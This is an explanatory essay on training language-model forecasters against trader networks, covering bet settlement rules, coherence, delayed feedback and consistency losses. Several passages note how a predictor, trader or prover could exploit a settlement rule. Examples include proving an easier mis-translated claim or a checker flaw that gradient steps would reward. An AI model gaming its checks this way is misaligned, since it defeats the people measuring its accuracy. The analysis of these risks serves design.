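Using a trained predictor saves the most computation in finding prices. MarketMaker starts a new search every day, whereas a trained predictor can price a new claim in a single run of the network. The search happens during training, and the predictor has to generalize to claims that were not in any training batch.

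### The proposals so far

The idea of changing the trader class is as old as the theory. The post *Logical inductors contain logical inductors over other complexity classes* calls the choice of polynomial time "rather arbitrary" and relates it to exponential time. If a predictor is safe against polynomial-time traders, its prices on days 4, 16, 256, 65,536 and so on, where the nth number is 2^(2^n), form a sequence that is safe against exponential-time traders. By 2021, people discussing the theory on forums had suggested much smaller classes, including the functions that a neural network with a billion weights can represent. Such a network runs in polynomial time but can't carry out every polynomial-time strategy, so the resulting prices would be less reliable. These suggestions did not include a method for training such a trader.

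Pozorski's master's thesis, *Parafinitary Learning* (University of Georgia, 2021), combined the definitions from the 2016 paper with neural learning. A group of small networks sorts points into two classes. Their average output, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, is the price of the claim that a point belongs to class 1. Once revealed, the true class counts only as evidence about which side of 0.5 the price should have been on. If a class 1 point was priced at 0.7, the networks then train towards a random target between 0.7 and 1. If it was priced at 0.3, the target is between 0.5 and 1.

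Pozorski hoped that these milder targets would stop the networks' outputs from growing without limit as training pushed the networks toward exactly 0 or 1. In preliminary results, the networks kept most of their accuracy, but the growth continued. The scheme is not a min-max game. The networks don't buy or sell shares, have no budgets and aren't trained to profit from errors in the average. Pozorski left shares and budgets to future work.

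In February 2026, the economist Andrews proposed a penalty that uses an opponent that doesn't learn. A program writes a set of related events, such as rain in Boston, rain in New York, and rain in Boston but not in New York. A language model gives a probability for each, and a linear program then finds the portfolio with the highest guaranteed profit, subject to the cap of 1. A linear program is a standard method for finding the best solution when the goal and the limits are all sums of the unknowns multiplied by fixed numbers. The resulting profit can be used to measure the model's consistency or as a penalty during training.

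The penalty can be computed without knowing whether it rained. When it is zero, no Dutch book exists, so no further test of the same answers could find an inconsistency. Andrews recommends giving the model a fixed role for each set of questions, such as weather forecaster, because answers given in different roles may reasonably differ. The penalty is meant to complement other training, since consistent probabilities can still be badly wrong. As Dragonevskiy notes, Andrews's paper contains no training experiments.

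A linear program can find the best portfolio, but it needs a list of all the admissible worlds. Making that list requires knowing which claims are linked, and in ordinary text nobody has written that down. Training a trader is useful because it might learn to recognise the links itself.

In Dragonevskiy's scheme, from September 2026, the price of a claim is the probability that a language model gives to answering "yes" or "true" when asked about it. The trader class depends on how many claims a portfolio may include. With two, a trader can compare a claim with its negation, or the same claim in two question formats. With three, it can also use links such as "if A is higher than B and B is higher than C, then A is higher than C". The plan is to start with pairs and move on to larger groups. Training alternates between the language model and the trader, as in a generative adversarial network,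 where one network produces fake images and another learns to tell them from real ones.

Some versions of the scheme have no trader network, because a formula gives the best trader's profit for pairs. If a claim has price p and its negation has price q, the profit is |p + q − 1|/2. If the same claim has prices p and q in two formats, the profit is |p − q|/2. In another version, a small network divides a stake of 1 among eight ready-made portfolios. Four use real links. The other four are decoys that treat two unrelated claims as negations of each other, so they can't guarantee a profit. The network's inputs are the prices and surface features such as negation words, shared words and whether the question formats match. It has to learn from its profits which portfolios use real links.

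This trader bets only across linked claims, and it carries no wealth or shares from one batch to the next. It therefore has far less freedom than the trader in the min-max formula, which can buy or sell any claim in any combination.

There appear to be very few published proposals for such a game. Of those described here, only Dragonevskiy's trains a trader to bet against a predictor's probabilities. The most closely related work lacks either the betting or the opponent. Dragonevskiy cites Mannucci (2025), who trains networks against opponents in games of pure logic, without probabilities, and Liu and colleagues (2025), who use a second language model to judge whether reasoning is sound but do not have it bet on its judgments. Andrews cites Lee and colleagues (2025), who propose rewarding forecasting models for consistent answers but include no trader to search for inconsistencies.

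## How are bets on logical claims settled during training?

Training updates a network's weights many times a minute, and each update requires a score for how well the trader did. A proof may take years or never arrive. The designer therefore has to choose a settlement rule, which sets what a share pays and when. A rule that pays before there is a proof has to base the payout on something other than whether the claim is true, and the predictor then learns to price that instead.

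### Pay on proof or refutation

Under the most direct rule, a share pays $1 when the deductive process proves the claim and $0 when it proves the negation. Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate this with a predictor that prices "1+1=2" at 50 cents forever and a trader that buys one share a day. If the proof arrives on day t, the trader has spent at most 50t cents by then. After that, each new share costs 50 cents and pays $1 immediately.

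The designer must also decide what shares in a claim pay if the claim is still open when training ends. Suppose a generator produces 1,000 claims that all look alike to the predictor, and 500 of them are true. During training, a theorem prover proves 300 of the true claims and refutes 100 of the false ones. If open claims pay nothing, traders break even at a price of 0.30, the fraction of claims that the prover proves. For the negations, the break-even price is 0.10, so the prices of a claim and its negation add up to 0.40 when they should add up to 1. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2024), in *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable*, make the general point that such a market prices whether somebody will prove a claim, rather than whether it is true.

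The designer could instead refund all bets on open claims. The break-even price is then 300/400, or 0.75, and the negations get a price of 0.25. These prices are coherent, but only half of the claims are true.

Both versions can be exploited. If open claims pay nothing, a trader can sell shares in any famous conjecture and keep the money, because a proof is unlikely to appear before the run ends. If the bets are voided instead, a predictor can set any price for hard claims without being penalized.

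### Value holdings in every admissible world

The logical induction criterion values the trader's holdings in every admissible world, which gives a range of values. For example, one share of an open claim bought at 0.40 has a net value between −0.40 and +0.60. The criterion can use this range, but computing a gradient step requires a single number.

The top of the range is a poor choice because every bet on an open claim gains in some world, so the trader would be rewarded for any gamble. The most a trader can gain on one share at price p is the larger of 1 − p (from buying) and p (from selling), which is smallest at p = 0.5. Training would therefore also push the predictor's price for every open claim toward 0.5, whatever the evidence.

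The bottom of the range is safer, and its daily changes can serve as payoffs. In the three-day ledger with the digit of pi, the trader's worst-case worth fell by 4 on day 1 and by 3 on day 2, then rose by 10 on day 3, when "A or B" appeared. These changes add up to the final guaranteed profit of 3, so the trader never receives credit for more than it has secured. But the trader takes the losses when it buys and receives the gain only when the proof arrives, so if training rewarded only quick results, it would learn not to trade.

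### Pay only the guaranteed profit

A game with separate batches can pay the trader its guaranteed profit as soon as each batch ends. Dragonevskiy points out that when a generator supplies the claims, this payoff is exact and takes little compute to calculate.

The drawback is that a bet on an isolated claim never guarantees a profit, because at any price strictly between 0 and 1, a buyer loses if the claim is false and a seller loses if it is true. A consistent predictor can therefore avoid all losses even if it is wrong. Dragonevskiy's example is a coherent flat-earther, whom traders cannot exploit with purely logical bets.

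Traders can exploit mistakes in the list of admissible worlds. In formal logic, "if it rains, the match is off" is true whenever it stays dry. Ordinary speakers usually mean something stronger, so they may reasonably give the sentence a lower probability than the formal reading requires. A trader could then make a "guaranteed" profit from a language model that understood the sentence correctly. For this reason, Dragonevskiy treats results on such conditionals as exploratory.

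### Pay by the predictor's own later price

If the game allows bets on price movements, the trader's payoff is the change in price between two moments. This gives a quick payoff on any claim, whether or not it has been proved or disproved.

The weakness is that the predictor now decides the payoff. If it never changes a price, no trader can earn anything, even if every price is wrong. The trader can also influence the payoff, because a gradient step raises the price of whatever the trader buys. Suppose the trader buys at 0.40, the step moves the price to 0.45, and the trader sells there. It gains 5 cents a share by moving the price, and will learn to do so again. The 2016 algorithm limits this because MarketMaker takes the combined trader's orders into account before it posts prices.

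A partial remedy is to take the later price from a copy of the predictor that did not train on those orders. The later price must still be tied to whether the claim is true, which a proof can establish. If a proof arrives on day 100, it can correct the price from day 99, which then corrects the price from day 98, and so on. Reinforcement learning, in which programs learn from rewards, uses the same method, called temporal-difference learning.

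| Rule | When the payoff arrives | What the predictor learns to price | Abuse by the predictor | Abuse by the trader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay on proof, open claims pay 0 | at the proof or the end of the run | whether a proof will come in time | few openings, since the prover decides | selling claims too hard to prove |
| Pay on proof, open claims refunded | at the proof | truth among the claims that get settled | any price on hard claims | few openings if the prover is sound |
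| Best admissible world | at once | nothing useful, since open claims go to 0.5 | posting 0.5 | any gamble |
| Change in the worst admissible world | loss at once, gain at the proof | consistency with proofs so far | leaving open claims mispriced | few openings |
| Guaranteed profit per batch | at once | consistency within the batch | consistent but false prices | errors in the list of worlds |
| Later price | after a few steps | its own later opinion | never changing its mind | pushing prices up, then selling |

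These rules can be combined. For example, most of the training signal can come from guaranteed profit, while the relatively few claims with proofs tie the predictions to known truth values.

### Guaranteed profit is a distance

For a finite set of claims, the most profit a trader can guarantee per unit staked equals the largest gap between the posted prices and the nearest coherent prices.

Let the posted prices be p_1 to p_m. Prices q_1 to q_m are coherent if they are a weighted average of the admissible worlds. The nearest coherent prices minimize the largest gap, max_j |q_j − p_j|. Let d be this minimum. Dragonevskiy proves the result from a minimax theorem, but a more elementary proof takes two steps.

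The first step shows that no trader can secure more than d. A portfolio's profit in its worst world is at most its average profit over any mixture of worlds, including the mixture that produces q. So

guaranteed profit ≤ Σ_j x_j × (q_j − p_j) ≤ d × Σ_j |x_j| ≤ d,

because each gap is at most d and the cap limits the total order to 1.

It remains to find a portfolio that secures d. If d is zero, doing nothing is enough. Otherwise, take all the lists of prices that differ from the posted ones by less than d on every claim. They fill an m-dimensional cube with p at its centre, and no coherent prices lie inside it. The coherent prices fill a solid of their own, with flat faces and no dents. Two such solids that don't overlap always have room for a flat surface between them. The surface has an equation of the form Σ_j x_j × (price of j) = constant, and its coefficients, scaled so that their sizes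 add up to 1, are the trader's orders. Inside the cube, the left-hand side comes as close as we like to Σ_j x_j p_j + d. Every admissible world is on the other side of the surface, so

Σ_j x_j w_j ≥ Σ_j x_j p_j + d.

Moving the prices to the left shows that the portfolio earns at least d in every admissible world.

For example, suppose a predictor prices A and "not A" at 0.6 each. Coherent prices have the form t and 1 − t. At t = 0.5, both are 0.1 below the predictor's prices, and any other t makes one of the gaps larger, so d is 0.1. The matching portfolio sells half a share of each claim. The trader receives 0.30 + 0.30 = 0.60 and pays out 0.50 whichever claim is true, for a profit of 0.10.

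The measure uses the largest gap, not the sum of the gaps, so the same total error looks smaller when it is spread over more claims. If exactly one of two claims must be true and their prices add up to 1.2, the guaranteed profit is 0.1. With twenty such claims and the same total price, the profit may be only 0.01, because the trader has to divide its unit stake among all twenty. A designer comparing batches of different sizes needs to allow for this.

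### Claims that no finite check can settle

Pay on proof treats all claims alike, but some are much harder to settle than others. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh start with two kinds that are easy to settle. A verifiable claim will eventually be shown true if it is true. Their example is "Bob will die", and another is "this program halts". A share in such a claim can pay a dollar when the event happens. A falsifiable claim, such as "Bob is immortal" or "this program never halts", will eventually be shown false if it is false. A share in "Bob is immortal" can pay a dollar immediately, on condition that the holder gives it back if Bob dies.

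"There are infinitely many primes" fits neither description. It means that for every number there is a larger prime. A list of a billion primes doesn't prove this, and no finite search could refute it. A proof settles it for anyone who accepts the axioms. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) shows one in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh object to having to accept the axioms first. They would like a market to explain why people trust a formal theory. Ideally, the explanation would be that traders who use the theory make money.

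A limited search can give the wrong answer every day, so paying according to its result and correcting the payment later does not reliably replace a theory. Suppose that on day t, the rule checks a claim using only the numbers up to t. The claim "some number is at least as large as every number" is false, but the check would return "true" every day because t is at least as large as every number up to t.

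Let v(t, P) be the payout that a program assigns to claim P on day t. This payout should approach 1 if P is true and 0 if P is false. They proved that no program achieves this for all claims of arithmetic with four alternating layers of "for every" and "there is". The statement "v(t, P) approaches 1" has only three layers: for every margin of error, there is a day such that, on every later day, the payout is within that margin of 1. A successful program would therefore turn every four-layer claim into an equivalent three-layer one, which logicians have proved impossible. For the same reason, no program can pay by a logarithmic scoring rule that becomes correct in the limit.

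Shoenfield's limit lemma, a textbook theorem, implies that no program can do this even for all two-layer claims, such as those of the form "this program prints infinitely many 1s".

### A game between holder and issuer

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh propose to settle such claims by a game, adapted from the logician Jaakko Hintikka, between the holder of a share and its issuer, who must pay if the claim wins. When the claim begins with "there is", the holder names a finite set of candidates. When it begins with "for every", the issuer names a finite set of challenges. The two players take turns until no such phrases remain, and a finite calculation then decides who gets the dollar.

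For the claim about primes, the issuer moves first and might choose 100. The holder answers 101, and a calculation confirms that 101 is prime and larger than 100. Euclid's proof gives the holder an answer to any challenge: multiply all the numbers up to the one named, add 1, and take the smallest prime factor. For 5, that gives 121, whose smallest prime factor is 11. The game also handles the claim that the daily check got wrong, because the holder has to name the supposedly largest number first and the issuer then replies with a larger one.

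In their market, each participant consists of a program that trades and a program that plays the game, and it risks only its own money. The market sets the price of a claim where demand for it balances demand for its negation. They prove that no participant can exploit these prices. They define exploitation using only the cash a participant holds, whereas the 2016 definition uses what its shares would be worth in each admissible world.

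They prove that the price of every claim converges, for the same reason that a logical inductor's prices do. They also prove that the price approaches 1 if the holder has a computable strategy that beats every computable opponent, and 0 if the issuer has one.

The authors admit that their theorems don't determine what price a claim approaches if neither side has a computable winning strategy. This can happen even when the claim is true, because the winning strategy may be one that no program can carry out. The limiting prices also break a law of ordinary probability, since the price of "some number has this property" need not be the limit of the prices of "some number up to n has this property" as n grows. Traders also lose the usual incentive to bid until the price matches their own probability. In practice, one side may need much more computing power than the other, and the price would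 then partly reflect the cost of that computing. The authors suggest a separate market for game-playing programs, so that traders can see this cost and allow for it.

Settling bets through this game suits training because the game ends after a few moves, but the payout depends on the players' skill as well as on whether the claim is true. Suppose the claim is that a program never halts, when in fact it halts at step 2 billion. An issuer that can check only the first million steps will name a step in that range and lose, so the holder collects a dollar on a false claim. In the theoretical market, a better player eventually appears, but a training run may end before that happens. The 2024 paper contains no experiments.

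### What delay costs

Even when a proof arrives, the delay slows learning. Researchers measure this effect by regret, which is how much more a learner loses than the best fixed strategy in hindsight would have lost. Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013), in *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, found that delay adds to regret when outcomes are random but multiplies it when an adversary chooses them.

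Delayed feedback can multiply a learner's regret. If feedback arrives nine rounds late, a designer could run ten copies of the learner in rotation, so that each gets its feedback before its next turn. Each copy then learns from only a tenth of the data. If a single copy's regret over n rounds is √n, the ten copies together have a regret of 10 × √(n/10), or about 3.2 × √n. A trained trader is an adversary, so the multiplied regret may well be the one that applies to a training game.

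Proofs can take arbitrarily long to arrive, which is harder still to handle. *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* (Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor, 2016) reports that earlier methods for this case needed strong assumptions or gave only weak performance bounds. The paper's method converges in the limit when outcomes are random.

Late feedback also makes calibration hard to judge. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a list of claims in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. Each block has its own very remote digit of pi, and its claims are all true if that digit is even and all false if it is odd. A reasoner who can't compute the digits should give every claim a probability of 0.5. But when a block ends, it makes up about 90% of the list so far, so the share of all claims that have been true is about 90% or more after a true block and about 10% or less after a false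 one. The reasoner therefore looks badly calibrated nearly all the time, even though its prices were right. A training batch can have the same defect, because ten thousand claims that all depend on one unknown fact provide about as much evidence on calibration as a single claim.

"Logical Induction" (2016) proves two results about the average difference between a logical inductor's prices and the truth. For any efficiently generated list of decidable claims, this average returns to zero again and again, but it may stray far from zero in between. The stronger result, unbiasedness from feedback, is that the average converges to zero, but it holds only if the claims are spaced widely enough for an efficient program to work out each answer before the inductor has to price the next claim. If deciding the claim of day n takes about n² steps, for example, the theorem covers the claims of days 2,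 4, 16, 256 and 65,536, but not the claims in between.

### The claims that settle first

A theorem prover mostly settles the easy claims during a training run. In the earlier example, it settled 400 of 1,000 claims, and 75% of those were true. A predictor that learned to price such claims at 0.75 would look perfectly calibrated on the settled ones, but only 200 of the 600 claims still open (33%) are true.

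The theorem on unbiasedness from feedback does not guarantee that this predictor is unbiased, because it concerns averages over claims selected without knowing the answers, and the training run averages only over claims the prover settled. A network might learn to distinguish hard claims from easy ones, but it would get no feedback on what probabilities to assign to the hard ones.

Bets across linked claims help a little with claims that are still open. If an open claim implies one that the prover has refuted, a trader can profit from any price above zero on the open claim. An evaluator can also sort settled claims by how long their proofs took and check whether calibration gets worse as proof time increases. A steady decline would suggest that prices on open claims may be poorly calibrated too, though the absence of a decline would not prove that they are well calibrated.

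A cleaner method is to fix a list of claims in advance and settle every one. For example, a designer could randomly choose 10,000 programs that each stop within an hour, give the predictor one second to assign a probability to a claim about each program's output, and then run them all. This removes selection bias within that family of claims, but it still leaves out the claims that nobody knows how to settle, where a user would most want a probability.

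### The Riemann hypothesis as a share

In 1859, Bernhard Riemann proposed his hypothesis about the distribution of prime numbers. Under pay on proof, a share bought that year would have paid nothing for 167 years. Any training run in that period would have treated the hypothesis as open, no matter how much evidence mathematicians gathered.

Other settlement rules would have done better. A single counterexample would have refuted the Riemann hypothesis by a finite calculation, so a share could have paid a dollar at once, to be returned on refutation. Its holder would have kept the dollar throughout. Traders could also have bet across linked claims, because the generalized Riemann hypothesis implies the ordinary one. If a predictor had given 0.8 to the generalized version and 0.7 to the ordinary one, a trader could have made a guaranteed profit of 0.05 without a proof of either.

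On November 20, 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge of the AI company Anthropic released a proof found with the company's AI model, Claude. It runs to 17 million lines of Lean. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it. Mathlib is Lean's main mathematical library. The certificate rests on four conditions, which amount to a careful settlement rule:

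- the formal statement really expresses the Riemann hypothesis;
- the code compiles without errors;
- the theorem it proves is exactly that statement;
- independent checkers accept the proof.

A machine can do only the last two or three of these. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had already supplied a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis, and specialists had vetted it. If the statement were wrong, a prover could collect the dollar by proving something easier that only resembles the claim. This is probably the most serious opening for abuse when a generator translates thousands of claims into Lean automatically, because no expert will read each translation.

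The other conditions guard against faults in the software. The Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* notes that Lean has had bugs, but programmers have written its core checker in several languages, and a bug in one version is unlikely to recur in another. Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) records that all 175,187 modules compiled and that the main theorems used only Lean's three standard axioms. One independent checker accepted the full proof in under 28 minutes. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) adds that the checks ran on an inert export, isolating them from any malicious code in the source files. These precautions matter more in training, because gradient steps would reward a prover for finding any flaw in the checker.

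Different institutions settle the same claim at different times. The Lean communities needed one day to settle the Riemann hypothesis. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, requires publication, general acceptance by mathematicians and a wait of at least two years, as International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* explains.

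### What automated provers now supply

Garrabrant and colleagues suggested in 2016 that a deductive process could be a community of mathematicians who submit machine-checked proofs to a curated database. Mathlib is now such a database, and AI systems have begun to produce checked proofs too. According to the timeline on Lean's website, in October 2025 the company Harmonic released Aristotle, an AI prover that works with Lean, and a Lean proof written largely by AI resolved problem 707 on a list of questions by the mathematician Paul Erdős. In November, *Nature* published Google DeepMind's paper on the system that reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad after learning by trying to prove or disprove millions of problems in Lean.

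A designer can therefore obtain settled claims ranging from school competition problems to research conjectures. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis also supplies a huge number of intermediate theorems, but they are all steps in a single argument, so they are no more independent than the blocks of claims about digits of pi.

Provers also supply mostly true claims. If a training set contains only theorems, a predictor that assigns probability 1 to every claim makes no errors on it. Adding the negation of each theorem supplies false claims, but a network could learn to detect the word "not" and ignore the mathematics. Plausible false claims with refutations are more useful but harder to collect.

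The Equational Theories Project, which the Lean timeline lists as complete in late 2025, avoids several of these problems. Its participants took about 4,700 simple algebraic laws and asked, for every pair, whether the first implies the second. Of the roughly 22 million questions, many had the answer yes and many had the answer no. People and automated provers settled them all, including the hard ones, and checked the answers in Lean. The claims are also linked, since if one law implies a second and the second implies a third, the first implies the third. A trader could bet on those links immediately, and the known answers could serve as the anchor.

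## Does the game teach anything that ordinary training on a scoring rule does not?

When many claims have known answers, a designer could leave out the trader and train the predictor directly on those answers. The usual loss is the Brier score, the squared difference between the price and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one. A forum writer puzzled by logical induction called this "the naive approach" and argued that it should lead to much the same prices as training against traders. The writer reasoned that a strategy that exploits a predictor must detect when the predictor's prices are wrong. A slightly longer program could run the strategy and correct the prices, so a good enough search for accurate predictors would find that program.

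### A trader's profit as a saving in Brier loss

The argument becomes exact if the trader pays a cost that rises with the square of its order. Suppose that a claim has price p and outcome w, and that the trader buys f shares and pays an extra f²/2. Its profit is

f × (w − p) − f²/2 = ½ × (w − p)² − ½ × (w − (p + f))²,

as multiplying out the right-hand side confirms. The right-hand side is half the Brier loss at price p minus half the Brier loss at price p + f. Ordering f shares therefore amounts to proposing that the price move by f, and the trader earns half of what the move would save. If a trader makes money on average, adding its orders to the prices gives a more accurate predictor.

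Let q be the probability that the claim is true, given everything the predictor and the trader can see. The trader's expected profit, f × (q − p) − f²/2, is largest at f = q − p, where it equals (q − p)²/2. The predictor's expected Brier loss is q(1 − q) + (q − p)². The best predictor with the same information would report q and have an expected loss of q(1 − q), so the excess loss is (q − p)², and the best trader earns half of it.

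For example, suppose the predictor posts a price of 0.60 for a group of claims that look alike, and 80% of them are true. Its average Brier loss is 0.8 × 0.4² + 0.2 × 0.6² = 0.20. A price of 0.80 would give a loss of 0.16, so the excess loss is 0.04. The best trader buys 0.2 shares of each claim, gains 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 on average, pays a cost of 0.02 and keeps 0.02.

The training steps match too. Against the best trader, a gradient step that treats the orders as fixed raises the price in proportion to q − p, and a step on half the Brier loss does the same on average. A half-trained trader gives only a rough estimate of this step. On settled claims, with equal information and capacity, the game is therefore an indirect and probably noisier way to do ordinary regression, which fits predictions to data by reducing squared error. If stakes are capped at one share per claim, the best trader earns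 the gap between q and p rather than half its square. Small errors then count for more, but the profit still disappears only when p equals q.

The same link between accuracy and profit appears with real market prices. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) describes language models trained on the outcomes of past forecasting questions. The best combination of them reached a Brier score of 0.190. In simulated bets at the prices of Polymarket, a prediction market, it made $52, a return of 10%.

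### When the two players differ

The equivalence requires a trader that sees what the predictor sees and can represent the predictor's errors. A weaker trader makes the game less demanding than regression. For instance, a trader that must place the same order on every claim earns nothing from a predictor that prices every claim at the overall proportion of true claims. Brier training would still teach that predictor to price likely claims higher than unlikely ones.

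*Minimax Estimation of Conditional Moment Models* (Dikkala, Lewis and colleagues, 2020) analyses a similar game for problems in economics, with a squared penalty on the adversary's function. The modeller and adversary can see different variables, in which case the game removes only the errors that can be detected from the adversary's variables. The main accuracy result also requires the adversary's class of functions to contain, at least approximately, the differences between the modeller's possible answers. A designer who replaces a scoring rule with a small trader network loses this assurance of accuracy.

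### The best predictor in limited time

In mathematics, the text of a claim usually already determines whether it is true, so q, the probability given everything the players can see, would be 0 or 1 with unlimited computation. The useful comparison is with the best predictor that can run in the available time.

Kosoy (2016), in *Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators*, makes this comparison for questions drawn at random from some source. An estimator is optimal if no other polynomial-time program has an average squared error lower by more than a vanishing amount. Kosoy proves that this is roughly equivalent to no efficient test being able to predict the estimator's errors. A test is a program that outputs a number for each question, like a trader choosing how many shares to buy.

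A predictor with a small excess Brier loss can still lose a much larger amount to a trader. Suppose a trader that orders between −1 and 1 shares gains c per claim on average before costs. If it multiplies its orders by c, it gains c² and pays at most c²/2, so its orders show how to cut Brier loss by at least c². A predictor whose excess loss is 0.0001 could therefore lose up to 0.01 per claim to such a trader before costs.

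Kosoy also gives a construction very close to the forum writer's proposal. It applies to sources from which an efficient program can draw questions along with unbiased estimates of the answers. The estimator runs every program up to a certain length on a sample of these questions and uses the program with the smallest squared error. Optimal estimators of a slightly stricter kind are also consistent in the sense that, if two properties exclude each other, the sum of their estimates is an optimal estimate for "one or the other". So on questions of this sort, an accurate estimator is also consistent without a trader to enforce it.

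*Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) proves a related result for networks. It uses auditors, which are functions that take an example and its prediction and output a number between −1 and 1. This number works like an order for shares, and a predictor is multicalibrated if no auditor in a given class would gain more than a small amount γ per example. The term is used because such a predictor is calibrated within many groups at once.

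If an auditor with k nodes gains more than γ, attaching it to the predictor produces a network about k nodes larger, with a squared loss that is lower by more than γ². The lowest loss that networks of a given size can achieve is at most 1, never rises as they grow and can't fall below 0, so drops this large can happen at only a limited number of sizes. At every other size, a network with nearly the lowest loss must already be multicalibrated. For auditors with 1,000 nodes, the number of exceptions is at most about 100,000 when γ = 0.1 and at most about 10 million when γ = 0.01.

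This result supports the sceptic, but it concerns the best network of each size, and Błasiok and colleagues stress that it doesn't cover the networks that gradient training finds. It also requires predictors much larger than the auditors. With a simple method such as logistic regression, the predictor with the lowest loss may not even be calibrated overall. And because the auditor's gain is averaged over all examples, the result guarantees little for small groups.

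### Rare patterns and chosen claims

Errors on a small group of claims can matter under the logical induction criterion because it counts a trader's total gains, while ordinary training reduces average loss. Suppose an easily recognised kind of claim appears on days 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on. These claims are always true, and the deductive process proves each one by the next day, but the predictor always prices them at 0.50. Its other prices are as good as possible. After a million days, the 1,000 such claims have added only 0.00025 to the average Brier loss, and this excess tends to zero. Yet a trader that bought one share each time has made $500 while never risking more than 50 cents. Its gains grow without limit, so a predictor can have the best possible long-run average loss and still fail the criterion.

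A training game doesn't automatically do better than ordinary training on a scoring rule. If the trader's objective is its average profit over batches, a pattern that appears once in a thousand batches has as little effect on the trader's training as on the predictor's. The game helps with such a pattern only if the trader can make it appear more often.

The game would teach something extra if the trader could choose which claims to trade. Suppose one claim in 10,000 is false but has a price of 0.90. These claims add only 0.000081 to the average squared loss, but a trader who could pick them would earn 90 cents on every share sold. An attacker would pick them too, and an ordinary user with an unusual interest might come across them by accident. Training against a trader that searches for such claims therefore provides protection that training on a random sample doesn't.

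A sceptic can still argue that the useful part is the trader's search for errors, not the betting. Once the trader has found claims that the predictor prices badly, the designer can work out whether they are true, add them to the training data and train with the Brier loss. The trader then contributes a better choice of examples, and any other search for the predictor's worst errors might work as well. Both kinds of search also have to exclude claims built around a secret answer, such as claims about the factors of a number made by multiplying two primes that only the trader knows.

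### Claims without an answer

Brier training provides no signal on a claim that has no outcome. One of Kosoy's examples is the claim that no odd number is perfect (equal to the sum of its smaller divisors, as 6 = 1 + 2 + 3 is), which mathematicians may never settle.

A predictor might apply what it has learned from settled claims to open ones, but a theorem prover tends to settle the easier claims, so open claims can differ systematically from settled ones. Guaranteed profit provides a training signal on open claims directly, because it can be calculated from the prices of logically linked claims without knowing which are true.

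This signal can even guarantee an improvement in accuracy. Dragonevskiy extends an earlier theorem to show that moving inconsistent prices to the nearest consistent ones, measured by the sum of squared changes, lowers their total Brier loss however the claims turn out. For example, if a predictor gives 0.9 to A and 0.5 to "not A", the nearest consistent prices are 0.7 and 0.3. The total loss falls from 0.26 to 0.18 if A is true, and from 1.06 to 0.98 if A is false. The loss falls by 0.08 either way, even if nobody ever learns whether A is true.

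The guarantee applies to the total loss on the pair, not to the loss on each claim. If A is true, the loss on A rises from 0.01 to 0.09, because the correction lowers A's good price to make it consistent with the worse price for "not A". Someone who only cares about A would then have been better off with the inconsistent predictor. When the link between the claims is already known, the correction also doesn't need a trained trader, since a short calculation finds the nearest consistent prices.

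### Two authors who disagree

A predictor can also assign different probabilities to different phrasings of the same claim. Dragonevskiy proves that this can result from next-token training, the standard way to train a language model, in which the model learns to predict each next piece of a text.

Suppose two authors each wrote half of the training text. One always asserts a certain claim and the other always denies it. The first writes formally 70% of the time and the second 30% of the time. Since 70% of the formal texts come from the first author, the model that predicts this text best gives the claim a probability of 0.7 in a formal context and 0.3 in an informal one. If a share pays $1 when the claim is true, a trader can sell one for 70 cents in the formal context and buy one for 30 cents in the informal context. The two shares cancel, so the trader keeps 40 cents whether or not the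 claim is true. If the trader is limited to one share in total, the profit is 20 cents. More text or a larger model doesn't remove this profit, because it only brings the prices closer to 70 and 30 cents.

Style indicates who is writing in this collection of texts, so a good predictor should use it. Dragonevskiy accepts this objection to making the two prices match, but replies that they have to match only across phrasings that the people deploying the model have declared equivalent. A user who chooses a language or question format isn't a random draw from the original authors, so the choice isn't evidence about the claim. Next-token training can't make this distinction because it isn't given the list of equivalent phrasings.

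The reply is convincing for arbitrary choices of wording, such as whether the answer should be "yes" or "true", but weaker where the wording carries information. People are probably more likely to ask why a minister resigned when the minister did resign, and a penalty on every difference between phrasings would discard that evidence.

The theorem also concerns predicting what authors write, not whether the claim is true. A Brier loss on the true answer would pull both prices towards that answer. If a designer asked settled questions in randomly chosen phrasings, the phrasing would carry no evidence, and the best predictor would ignore it. A scoring rule can therefore fix the problem for settled claims without a trader in principle, but it may not be enough in practice, since this kind of loss alone did not improve agreement across formats in Dragonevskiy's experiments. For open claims, some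 part of the training has to compare the two prices directly.

### Consistency without an adversary

A training loss can make that comparison without an opponent. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that standard training can't detect when a model changes its answer to suit the user's stated opinion, because it scores each answer separately. They propose adding a loss term that scores related answers together, with a fixed rule or another language model as judge. They concede that ordinary training might also produce consistency if the data cover enough cases. They also warn that a model could satisfy the new term by being so cautious that it never contradicts itself, so they would keep an ordinary loss alongside it, much as the trading game needs an anchor.

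*Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence of how much consistency comes from accuracy training alone. It describes an 8-billion-parameter language model trained by reinforcement learning on about 52,000 questions generated from news articles and 2,000 yes-or-no questions. The reward depended on accuracy and a form of the Brier score, and did not compare related answers.

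They then tested the model with ten checks from *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024). Each check measures the profit a trader could guarantee against a market maker whose prices move as the trader buys. On this scale, giving a claim a probability of 0.5 and its negation 0.6 is a violation of about 0.01. Training reduced the average violation from 0.031 to 0.026, or about 15%. Violations involving "A and B" fell by 75%, and those involving one claim that implies another fell by 67%.

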